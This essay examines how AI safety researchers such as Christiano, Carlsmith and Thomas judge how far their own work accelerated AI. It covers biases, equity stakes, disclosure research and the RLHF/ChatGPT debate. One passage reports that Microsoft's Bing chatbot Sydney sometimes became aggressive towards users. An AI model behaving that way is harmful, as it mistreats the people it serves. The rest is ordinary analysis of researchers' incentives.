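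In the 2008 survey, some people received no money but read an appeal stressing that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was important. The gap was 9.9 points without any incentive, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the appeal. But the appeal mostly replaced congenial errors with uncongenial ones, and the share of correct answers hardly changed, at 33.5 percent with the appeal and 33.2 percent without it. If colleagues urge a researcher to be honest about how far she accelerated AI, she might likewise raise her estimate without making it more accurate.

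In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues found that small payments for correct answers sharply narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. The gap narrowed further when they also paid people for answering "don't know", so some people who had given answers that suited their party must have known they were guessing. Bullock and colleagues concluded that the parties' disagreement about facts may be more illusory than real.

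The unpaid respondents may still have believed their answers. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may assume it is high because a Republican is president. If she can earn $2, she may think for longer and notice that this is a poor way to guess. *Expressive Survey Responding*, a review by Malka and Adelman, found limited and ambiguous evidence that people knowingly misreport their beliefs on divisive political matters.

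Paying people for accuracy also reduces bias less when they can't already know the answer. For *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) wrote 20 short claims based on social science findings that few people outside the field would have seen, and reversed half of them to make them false. Liberals and conservatives then judged which were true. Payment removed only about a third of the partisan bias. In a second study with stakes fifteen times as high, it removed even less, although the remaining bias cost participants an average of $7.20 each. In a third, participants could avoid any loss by marking doubtful claims as false, and most of the bias remained.

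*Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientist Matthew Graham asked people to predict economic statistics that the government had not yet released. People who could win $2 for a correct prediction spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, but Republicans and Democrats still disagreed about as much as before. The table also includes an experiment on political headlines from *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023). These researchers measured bias in different ways, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

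| What people judged | Payment for a correct answer | Reduction in partisan bias | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current economic facts | $1 or $2 | 47% | Prior and colleagues |
| True and false political headlines | Varied by experiment | About 30% | Rathje and colleagues |
| Unfamiliar claims | $0.10, with an equal penalty for errors | 33.5% | Stein and colleagues |
| Unfamiliar claims | $1.50, with an equal penalty for errors | 21.6% | Stein and colleagues |
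| Unreleased economic statistics | $2 | 14%, not statistically significant | Dolan |

A researcher's estimate of how far she accelerated AI resembles the cases in the lower rows more than the one in the first. She has no remembered fact to report, so if her wishes have biased her answer, she probably believes it, and a reward for accuracy would correct only part of the bias. Nobody could tell which estimates were accurate, and so whom to reward, but she could bet on related questions that will be settled, such as whether a rival will match an unpublished result by a certain date.

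### Excuses after the fact

A prediction that can fail is of little use if its author decides afterwards what counts as failure. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over about two decades, and in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he described how the experts defended forecasts that had gone wrong. Some said the predicted event had almost happened or was still going to happen. Others blamed a shock nobody could have foreseen, or said theirs was the right mistake to make because the opposite error would have been more dangerous.

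Any of these defences can be true. Events that a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance should fail to happen one time in five, so a miss doesn't necessarily mean she did anything wrong. But Tetlock's experts used the defences much more when they had been wrong than when they had been right. Few of those who had forecast correctly volunteered that they had nearly been wrong.

Suppose a researcher predicts that rivals will match her team's method within six months, and a year later none has. She could say that one group came close, that a chip shortage delayed everybody, or that somebody surely has it in secret. If she accepts one of these explanations, she can keep her belief about rivals unchanged. Suppose instead that she had put the chance that rivals were close at 50 percent, and had given close rivals an 80 percent chance of matching the method in time and distant rivals a 20 percent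 chance. When none matched it, she should have lowered her confidence that they were close to 20 percent.

A researcher who predicts that rival groups will catch up can avoid making excuses for a failed prediction by setting its terms before she knows the result. She would name the groups, the test they have to pass and the deadline, and list the excuses she will accept, perhaps a new export ban on chips but not "they nearly managed it". She should also write down what she will do if she is wrong, such as doubling her estimate of how far her work accelerated AI. A critic who expects the rivals to fail should agree to the same terms, because he can find excuses just as easily.

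### What a claim about another world implies about this one

People who say "AI would have come just as soon without me" usually also believe that rivals were close, or that other methods would have worked nearly as well. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, but those related beliefs have consequences that people can check.

If rivals were close, some of them should have found the method independently. Suppose a company used it for 18 months before publishing, and nobody outside showed any sign of having it during that time. If outside groups made the discovery once every three months on average, the chance of no discoveries in 18 months would be e^(−18/3), or about 0.25 percent. At an average of one every two years, it would be e^(−18/24), or about 47 percent. The lack of rival discoveries would therefore be about 190 times as likely at the slower rate.

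Rivals also keep secrets, which weakens this evidence a great deal. If outsiders would have heard about only 30 percent of the discoveries, the chance of silence is about 17 percent under the faster rate and 80 percent under the slower one, a ratio of only about five. Asking people who have left rival laboratories how much stayed secret might therefore be more useful than another search of published papers.

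Once the company publishes the method, a rival's version may be a copy, so the date of the rival's first experiment is better evidence of independent discovery than the date the rival published.

Investigators can test substitutes directly by training the same model with each method. They could test Christiano's claim that imitating good dialogues would have served about as well as RLHF this way. For example, users might rate a raw model 40 out of 100 for usefulness, a model trained with the researcher's method 80, and one trained with the substitute 72. The substitute would then supply 32 of the 40 points gained, or 80 percent. Investigators shouldn't use 80 percent as the replacement share, though, because the substitute's effect also depends on how useful a product had to be to attract the public. If it needed 70 points, the substitute would have launched the same boom, but if it needed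 75, the boom would have waited until someone improved the substitute. Developers have also learned a lot since the original method came out, partly by using it, so a fair test would give the substitute only the models, data and know-how available then.

Investment is harder to attribute, because a rise after a product's release might have happened anyway. Budgets that companies drew up before the release provide a baseline. If they planned to spend $100 billion and spent $130 billion, while comparable industries exceeded their budgets by 10 percent, about $20 billion is left to explain. A researcher who thinks the product changed little should expect this remainder to be small. If it is large, she can still argue that her method deserves only part of the credit for the product, or that something else raised spending that year.

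The easiest check is to compare a researcher's account with what she said beforehand. Suppose she wrote in a 2019 grant application that no other group was pursuing her method, and that without her the field would wait at least three years for it. In 2026 she writes that several groups had been within months of it in 2019. These statements can't both be right, and a reader can see this without knowing when AI would have arrived without her work.

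She may have learned something between the two statements. For example, a former rival may have told her that his team already had a working version in 2019. She can then say so, and readers can ask him. If she can't point to any such discovery, her later statement deserves no more trust than the application. At least one of the statements is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which, since she had a stake in the application too.

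Critics can misuse this check. "My work is important for safety" and "my work barely changed the pace of AI" are different claims, and both may be true. Ten years of almost anyone's posts and talks will also contain two sentences that seem to conflict. It would be fairer to choose which documents to compare, such as grant applications, before reading them, and to apply the check in the same way to researchers with small and large estimates.

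### Does declaring a stake help?

Few readers will check every self-assessment carefully. More often, they ask the author to declare her stake and then trust themselves to allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make matters worse. In their experiment, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. These advisers exaggerated more when their clients knew about the incentive, and the clients did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

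Suppose disclosing a conflict of interest leads an adviser to add another $4 to her figure and the client to subtract $2. If the client's guess would have been too high without the disclosure, it is now $2 further from the truth.

Cain and colleagues thought advisers might exaggerate to offset the discount they expected listeners to apply, or might feel that disclosing a conflict of interest had given them moral permission to be biased. They examined both explanations further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Moral permission seems more relevant to a researcher who has convinced herself that her effect was small. After writing "I own shares, so take this with a pinch of salt", she may feel that caution is the reader's job and stop looking for weaknesses in her own case.

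Later experiments have found more benefit from disclosure. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein let advisers decide whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who knew that their clients would be told about it were more likely to turn it down, so that they could truthfully report having none. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), Cain and Banker reported that other experiments suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms can reduce the harm. But they doubted that the favourable results would carry over to places like hospitals, because disclosure worked best in experiments that made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain had helped to make the original discovery, so he had a reputation at stake in this dispute, but readers can check his objection against the designs of the experiments.

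In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy again used coin jars but gave the advisers reputations to protect. They found that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Such competition presumably depends on clients finding out who advised them well, which is easy once someone counts the coins. A researcher who understates how far she accelerated AI doesn't run the same risk of being found out, because there is no comparable count to check her estimate against.

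Disclosure might therefore help most before a researcher has a stake. If she knows she will have to state the size of her shareholding whenever she writes about acceleration, she may ask for more of her pay in cash or leave the subject to someone else. Once she owns the shares, readers can learn from her disclosure where to look for bias but not how large it is, so if they double her estimate to be safe, they are guessing too.

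### Answering to other people

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that whether people think better when they have to justify themselves depends on the audience and the timing. People tend to be more self-critical if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience that wants accuracy and whose views they don't know. They tend to shift towards the audience's views if they know them, and to defend what they said if they have already committed themselves.

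A self-assessment on an internet forum meets few of these conditions. Its author usually knows what the regulars think, and she has already published her number by the time they question her. She might do better to be questioned first by a small panel that includes both people who want AI sooner and people who fear it, so that no single answer would please everyone. Lerner and Tetlock also found that it helps to judge people on how they reached a decision rather than on how it turned out. The panel could judge an estimate of acceleration only by how she reached it, so it would ask how she chose her inputs.

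Opponents can also design a test together, which researchers call an *adversarial collaboration*. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, by Martel and colleagues, came out of a dispute over whether prompting American conservatives to think about accuracy makes them more careful about the news they share. The two sides registered their plan in advance, pooled 21 studies with 27,828 participants, and ran the analysis in 70 different ways so that nobody could choose the analysis they preferred. The prompts helped conservatives in all 70 analyses. But the effect of one type of prompt, which asks people to evaluate a single headline, depended on their politics. One of the teams had regarded this as a critical test, so both sides had something to concede.

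A researcher and her critic could do the same with the model of days gained. If they disagreed about her share, replacement and catch-up, the illustrative inputs from earlier would give eight combinations:

| Supplied by others | Lost to catch-up | Days gained if her share was 0.5% | Days gained if her share was 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0% | 3.7 | 21.9 |
| 10% | 50% | 3.3 | 19.7 |
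| 10% | 0% | 6.6 | 39.4 |

The answers in the third column are all below a week, and those in the fourth are all above ten days. She and her critic should therefore start with her share, perhaps by asking her former colleagues, even if they would rather argue about rivals. They may still disagree at the end, but they will have published a range that neither chose alone. The method requires a critic who is willing to lose the argument, and both of them need access to the same evidence.

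Outside reviewers can sometimes get evidence that critics can't. Ideally, a reviewer should study the records and write down her own estimate before she reads the researcher's. Otherwise she may start from the researcher's number and only adjust it, much as the World Bank's evaluators start from the staff's report. But the company owns the records and decides what she may see and publish, as METR found when Anthropic redacted its assessment.

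The wish to be invited back can sway a reviewer, but the company can also get friendlier reviews by choosing whom to invite back. If ten reviewers disagree and the company renews access only for the five whose findings it prefers, next year's reviews will favour it even though every reviewer reports what she believes. Having someone else choose the reviewers would help, as would guaranteeing access for several years before the company sees any findings. Reviewers could also insist on the right to state, for each passage the company removes, whether that passage would have raised or lowered their published estimate.

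## Published self-assessments by AI safety researchers

Paul Christiano published an unusually specific estimate of his own effect on AI progress. He posted *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on an internet forum, where anyone could criticize it, in January 2023, two years after he left OpenAI and about two months after ChatGPT came out. Few commenters could have seen OpenAI's records, so they had to argue mostly from public information.

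Christiano first wrote about the idea behind RLHF in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered starting with feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to start with human feedback. Christiano hoped to have a version for language models by mid-2018, a schedule he later called about 2.5 times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving joined in mid-2017 and was even more convinced that language models were the right place to try RLHF. He started a larger team that completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. Ryan Lowe eventually led the work to put the results into production.

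This history includes people who could confirm or dispute his account. It also bears on the replacement argument. Irving might well have developed RLHF for language models at OpenAI without Christiano, so removing Christiano alone might have slowed the field only slightly. But Irving also saw RLHF as a step towards a further safety technique, so he too would have been absent if every safety researcher had stayed away from OpenAI.

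### Why Christiano thought the cost was small

Christiano argued that RLHF did little for AI companies' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to become more important, but thought this would also make it more certain that other people would develop it.

On this view, the acceleration is small early on because the method earns little, and small later because rivals would have it anyway. The argument is weakest for the period in between, when the method is valuable and rivals have not yet built it. Oliver Habryka's objection is in effect that ChatGPT came out during that period.

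Christiano also doubted that keeping AI less useful was a wise way to slow it down. He compared this to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. He preferred that the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because a field with low spending has more room for a sudden jump.

If training AI on human judgments could never lead to safe systems, most of the benefits he claimed for RLHF would not exist, and he agreed that this would be a powerful argument against the work. He did not believe that premise, but someone who does could accept his estimate of the acceleration and still conclude that RLHF research did more harm than good.

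### The footnote

Christiano added a footnote to his post long after publishing it, because people had interpreted the post in very different ways. In the footnote, he guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and had perhaps made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

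The percentage is consistent with the estimate in days, since 0.2 to 0.4 percent of four years is about three to six days. That conversion subtracts nothing for work others would have done in his place or caught up on later, so the percentage presumably describes what the field would have lost without him. If it instead described his total share of the work, and others would have done half of it and caught up on half of the rest, he would have accelerated AI by only about a day.

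The estimate can also be compared with the argument about ChatGPT. Christiano thought that skipping its release would have delayed AGI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka thought 8 to 16 weeks. If RLHF deserves half the credit for ChatGPT's effect (Habryka's minimum) and Christiano deserves a third of the credit for RLHF (a share chosen only for illustration), his part comes to about 1 to 5 days on his own figures and 9 to 19 days on Habryka's. The first range fits the footnote, so someone could be generous about Christiano's role and still accept "a few days" if they agree with him about how much ChatGPT mattered.

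Christiano conceded more in the footnote than in the post, where he had written that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". In the footnote he called his effect a big acceleration "in some sense" and thought it wrong to dismiss it as unimportant. By the tests described earlier, this admission is specific and includes numbers that critics can dispute. However, being one of the hundred people who did most to advance AI is also flattering, so it is hard to tell how far the admission went against his interests.

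He did not say in the post whether he held equity in OpenAI. His reputation was at stake, since he was one of the people most closely associated with RLHF, but that could have biased his estimate either up or down.

### What Habryka disputed

Habryka thought the events of the previous years counted against the replacement argument. He put the gap between GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, and ChatGPT at a year and a half, and said that no unconnected capabilities-focused laboratory had set up RLHF in that time. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, so the gap was about two and a half years, and the correct figure would have strengthened his case.

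Habryka also challenged Christiano on what Christiano had said before ChatGPT. He wrote that he had been warning people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI products. He recalled Christiano answering that if this were true, people focused on capabilities would already be working on it. He said he might be misremembering and suggested checking their old comments, since some of the discussion had taken place online.

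Christiano replied that his position had not changed, and that others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. This is compatible with the argument Habryka remembered, because companies may ignore a method while it earns nothing and adopt it quickly once it becomes profitable. They disagree about how long companies would have taken to notice RLHF and build it. Christiano is roughly right if it would have taken three months, and Habryka is roughly right if it would have taken two years.

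Conjecture gave chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a language model to write out its reasoning before answering, as an example of slow adoption. The technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon, and laboratories began training models to do it only after it became widely known. Anyone with access to a model could have tried it, so this is some evidence that researchers overlook valuable ideas for longer than they would in an efficient market. But it is one example, chosen by a critic, and a fair test would also count the ideas that several groups found at about the same time.

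To derive his figure for investment, Habryka guessed that about half of his $200–500 billion total for AI investment could vary from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. That made $50–125 billion dependent on products, and $10 billion for ChatGPT was 8 to 20 percent of it. He then multiplied the effect by three to five to allow for how directly he thought this money went towards AGI. The multiplier accounts for much of the gap between his estimate in weeks and Christiano's, and he admitted to "huge uncertainty" about the guess behind it.

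Christiano thought such figures needed a huge correction for replaceability. He preferred to ask how many dollars ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He expected people to notice sooner or later how good language models were, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. If he was right, much of the $10 billion would have arrived anyway, a few months later.

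Both men also said things that did not help their own side. Christiano wrote that the best argument that safety researchers had done harm concerned their part in training language models, which he had also worked on, rather than RLHF. Habryka called his own estimate "not enormously far away" from Christiano's. He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% after reports that it was the fastest-growing consumer product in history. This was a reasonable response to surprising news if he would also have lowered his estimate had the product grown slowly.

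### Was there a substitute for RLHF?

Two OpenAI models provided a rough test of whether imitation would have worked as well as RLHF. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model answers that people had rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, using RLHF with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. Another commenter had found the older model's dialogues unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was clearly better.

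OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, such as the training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Commenters also disagreed about whether the older method was an alternative to RLHF or a version of it, since it also relied on people's ratings. If it was a version, a small difference between the models would be weak evidence about what would have happened if nobody had researched training on human feedback.

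In February 2023 Habryka pointed to what looked like a better test, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. The chatbot, known as Sydney, sometimes became aggressive towards users, and the writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney showed what the next-best method produced, and the result was "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF, and offered to bet that if Microsoft relied on more supervised training instead, Sydney would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT.

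One objection was that Microsoft had done a poor job. Sydney repeated itself a great deal, which even older models trained without RLHF did not do, so a more careful team might have got much better results from the same method. Habryka accepted that this was plausible but remained sceptical.

Another commenter suggested that the two methods might produce good answers of similar quality but differ more in how often they produce terrible ones. Someone who generates five answers and picks the best will hardly notice the difference, whereas a large company worried about its reputation may refuse to release a model because of its worst answers. If so, both Christiano's claim that imitation worked nearly as well on ordinary tasks and Habryka's claim that it wasn't good enough for a mass product could be right.

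Later events did not settle the matter. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4, so Sydney differed from ChatGPT in its underlying model as well as its training. Microsoft also kept the chatbot on the market and limited the length of conversations, the kind of crude fix that Christiano had said could do a lot. That counts somewhat against "economically unviable". But cutting conversations short makes a product worse, and without a full account from Microsoft of how it trained Sydney, the episode can't show how much RLHF would have improved it. Habryka's prediction was worth making because it could have been proved wrong, but checking it required facts that only Microsoft had.

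### A judgment made on the way in

Joe Carlsmith published his assessment as he was about to start a job, whereas Christiano was judging work he had finished. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains his decision to leave Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, after almost seven years to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave.

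He gave a double-digit probability that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's entire future, and thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic itself would cause this or play an important part in it. He wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to try. In a footnote he added that Anthropic's researchers had played "a meaningful role in accelerating capabilities in the past", and gave Dario Amodei's work on early GPT models as an example.

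Carlsmith nevertheless judged Anthropic to be net positive for the world in expectation. He thought an AI company is well placed to do some useful work, such as studying the most advanced models and publishing evidence of danger, and that this outweighs Anthropic's role in speeding up AI and intensifying competition. He felt worse about the world when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he noted that this thought experiment is weakened by having to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He was also wary of any case for the company that relied on it making commercially crippling sacrifices.

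Carlsmith gave no figure for how far Anthropic had accelerated AI, although his verdict on the company depends on it. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's useful work lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, while its effect on the pace of AI raises it by 0.6 points. The company would then do more good than harm, but not if the second figure were 1.1. Since defensible estimates of acceleration can differ by a factor of 20, readers who share all his other views could still disagree with him about Anthropic.

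He also relied on a version of the replacement argument. He thought that only the prospect of somebody else building superintelligence could justify trying to build it, because the medical and economic benefits did not yet justify the risk. He noted that people can misuse this argument, for example when they mainly want to be involved.

The essay's admissions were easier for him to make than they might seem, because he had written publicly about these dangers for years and nobody would have expected him to deny them. They are still valuable because he put his views on record before he had worked with his new colleagues or owned any vested shares in the company. If he writes in 2028 that the danger is slight, readers will be able to see how far his views have changed and ask what he learned. He did have a stake when he wrote the essay, since he had already decided to take the job and had that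 decision to defend.

Carlsmith wrote that if he comes to see his job at Anthropic as a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave. An outsider can't easily tell whether he has followed through, because only he will know what he has concluded. He can write freely about AI in general, but he agreed to get Anthropic's approval for anything he publishes specifically about his work there, which would presumably include a later self-assessment.

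### Should safety researchers own shares?

A commenter named Adam asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking equity. Adam argued that people who evaluate Claude's character should make sure they won't lose huge sums if they conclude that further training or deployment is unsafe.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing equity would substantially reduce it, but the sum was too large for him to turn down casually. He mentioned what he could donate, as well as his own freedom and security, helping his family, and perhaps having children. Including these personal reasons makes his account more believable than if he had mentioned only charity. He decided to accept the equity for the time being and to keep reconsidering.

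He was less sure what the general rule should be. If only safety researchers gave up shares, and did so without compensation, their jobs would pay far less than capabilities jobs, and some good researchers who care about both safety and money would choose capabilities. A company could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total in cash. That would remove their stake in the share price, though an employee might still keep quiet to protect her salary.

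Drake Thomas, who worked on Anthropic's pretraining team as of October 2024, said his own equity hardly affected his decisions. He had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity. He expected other employees to donate much larger sums to causes he supports, so he estimated that without his own shares he would still have 99 percent as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. He said he had never noticed his equity influencing him when he argued inside the company for something that would cost it money.

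Someone replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Thomas accepted that outsiders should take the risk seriously and said he was biased in many ways, but believed that his equity contributed only a tiny part. He could be right, but he probably wouldn't have noticed a bias from his equity even if he had one, so the fact that he noticed nothing is very weak evidence. His point about other people's donations shows that selling his own shares would leave most of his altruistic stake in place, but not that this larger stake has no effect on him.

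In a later discussion of Anthropic, Thomas, an employee with shares in the company, described a similar danger in its leaders. He thought it extremely implausible that they were conspiring to deceive staff, but much more plausible that they sometimes reported things in selective and self-serving ways, which need not feel like deception to the person doing it. This is close to the definition of motivated reasoning.

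Thomas thought his friends, colleagues and surroundings distorted his judgment far more than money did. He guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco could easily have ten times as much influence as money on how a person thinks about these questions. Another commenter, who had heard a similar argument before, concluded instead that safety researchers should refuse equity and also plan for the influence of the people around them. That seems right, because a large bias from friends doesn't make a smaller one from equity harmless. The commenter added that the same applies to AI pessimists, who also have friends who agree with them.

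Some commenters were more concerned with how the equity looked to others than with how it affected Carlsmith's thinking. One suggested that an employee with shares might be more persuasive when she calls for caution inside the company, since she can tell colleagues that she would lose money too. This works badly outside the company, because many people assume that warnings about extinction are a form of advertising. Thomas had seriously considered giving up all his equity, mainly so that outsiders could see that at least one Anthropic employee was free of this bias.

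A financial stake can also come through a family member. Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and had left Open Philanthropy for a policy think tank when Scholl, in *All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies*, asked him whether he worried about being one of the people who would lose most from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to sell all her equity, that this was her decision, and that the shares carried important voting rights. Selling them would have reduced the couple's financial stake but also transferred those votes to somebody else.

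### People who left or gave up equity

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 without signing the agreement the company wanted from departing staff. In a thread on *simeon c s shortform*, he wrote that the equity he gave up was hard to value but would probably have been about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later announced that it would not take vested equity away from former employees. Kokotajlo couldn't have relied on that when he refused, so his refusal remains strong evidence that he meant what he said about the company.

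His financial sacrifice is not evidence of how far he or OpenAI had accelerated AI, because a person can give up a fortune for a belief that turns out to be false. People who left AI companies over safety have reached opposite conclusions. According to Nolan, seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic primarily because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Jacob Coxon later resigned from Anthropic and warned that it was behaving recklessly by continuing to develop advanced AI. NDTV reported in September that he had left before his equity vested. The founders and Coxon may all be sincere, but they can't all be right about whether Anthropic should be building such systems.

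Researchers can also leave AI companies for reasons that have little to do with acceleration. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, wrote when he left in 2024 that he wanted to be less biased, a reason that applies however much or little someone has accelerated AI. Carlsmith thought that if he ever left Anthropic, it would most likely be to do better work elsewhere.

Giving up equity removes one reason for researchers to want a low estimate of how far they accelerated AI, though the bias can remain after the equity is gone. But somebody who gave up a lot of money to leave may also want to believe that the company was dangerous enough to justify the sacrifice. simeon c suggested that AI safety funders could reward Kokotajlo with money or recognition, partly to encourage others to refuse such agreements. That would make it easier for people without savings to speak freely. But if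 departing researchers came to expect a reward, leaving would cost them less and so be weaker evidence of what they believe.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, came closer than any of these researchers to saying that his work had done serious harm. After leaving Google in 2023, he told The New York Times that a part of him regretted his life's work and that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done it. These statements are in tension, because he has little to regret if others would have done the work just as soon. He was expressing a feeling in an interview and gave no estimate that anyone could check.

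### The critics' own stakes

Habryka had been predicting for two years that RLHF would help companies sell AI, so a large effect from ChatGPT would have shown he was right. Conjecture does safety research itself and presumably competes for staff and funding with people who use other methods. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who reported colleagues' fears about Anthropic, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, according to Nolan. Demand for those benchmarks might grow if the public becomes more worried. None of this makes the critics wrong, and readers can check their arguments the same way they can check Christiano's.

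Conjecture argued that people should need overwhelming evidence before they advance AI for the sake of safety. This rule about when to act has no bearing on the best estimate of what has already happened. A person could accept the rule, decide that Christiano should never have worked on RLHF, and still agree that he accelerated AI by only a few days. Conjecture also called it "extremely laudable" that he had stated his position publicly. Critics have a practical reason to offer such praise, since researchers who expect only abuse for publishing their estimates will stop publishing them.

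The table covers the people who published the most detail. Habryka appears as a critic, so his row describes what he wrote about ChatGPT.

| Person | Cost admitted | Number for acceleration | Prediction others could check | Stake disclosed | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | He was among the 100 people who accelerated AI most | A few days | Imitation works nearly as well as RLHF | His role at OpenAI, but not whether he held equity | Public comments |
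| Habryka (critic) | Does not apply | 8–16 weeks for ChatGPT | Microsoft would need RLHF to fix Sydney | His earlier warnings about RLHF | Public comments |
| Carlsmith | Anthropic could help to cause human extinction, and its researchers accelerated AI | None | He will leave if he decides that the job is a mistake | Equity and other AI-related shares, but no amounts | Public comments |
| Thomas | Biases from friends, status and surroundings | None | None | Equity, half of it pledged, but no amount | Public comments |
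| Kokotajlo | None in the exchange about his equity | None | None | The share of family wealth he gave up | None in that exchange |

An investigator could add a better check to the first row without access to OpenAI's records. Christiano named several people who worked on RLHF or took over from him, including Irving, Lowe and Jan Leike. The investigator could ask each of them separately, without mentioning Christiano's estimate, how much later OpenAI would have had RLHF if he had taken another job, and then how much later if none of the safety researchers had been there. Researchers who worked at rival laboratories at the time could say how close they were to building it themselves.
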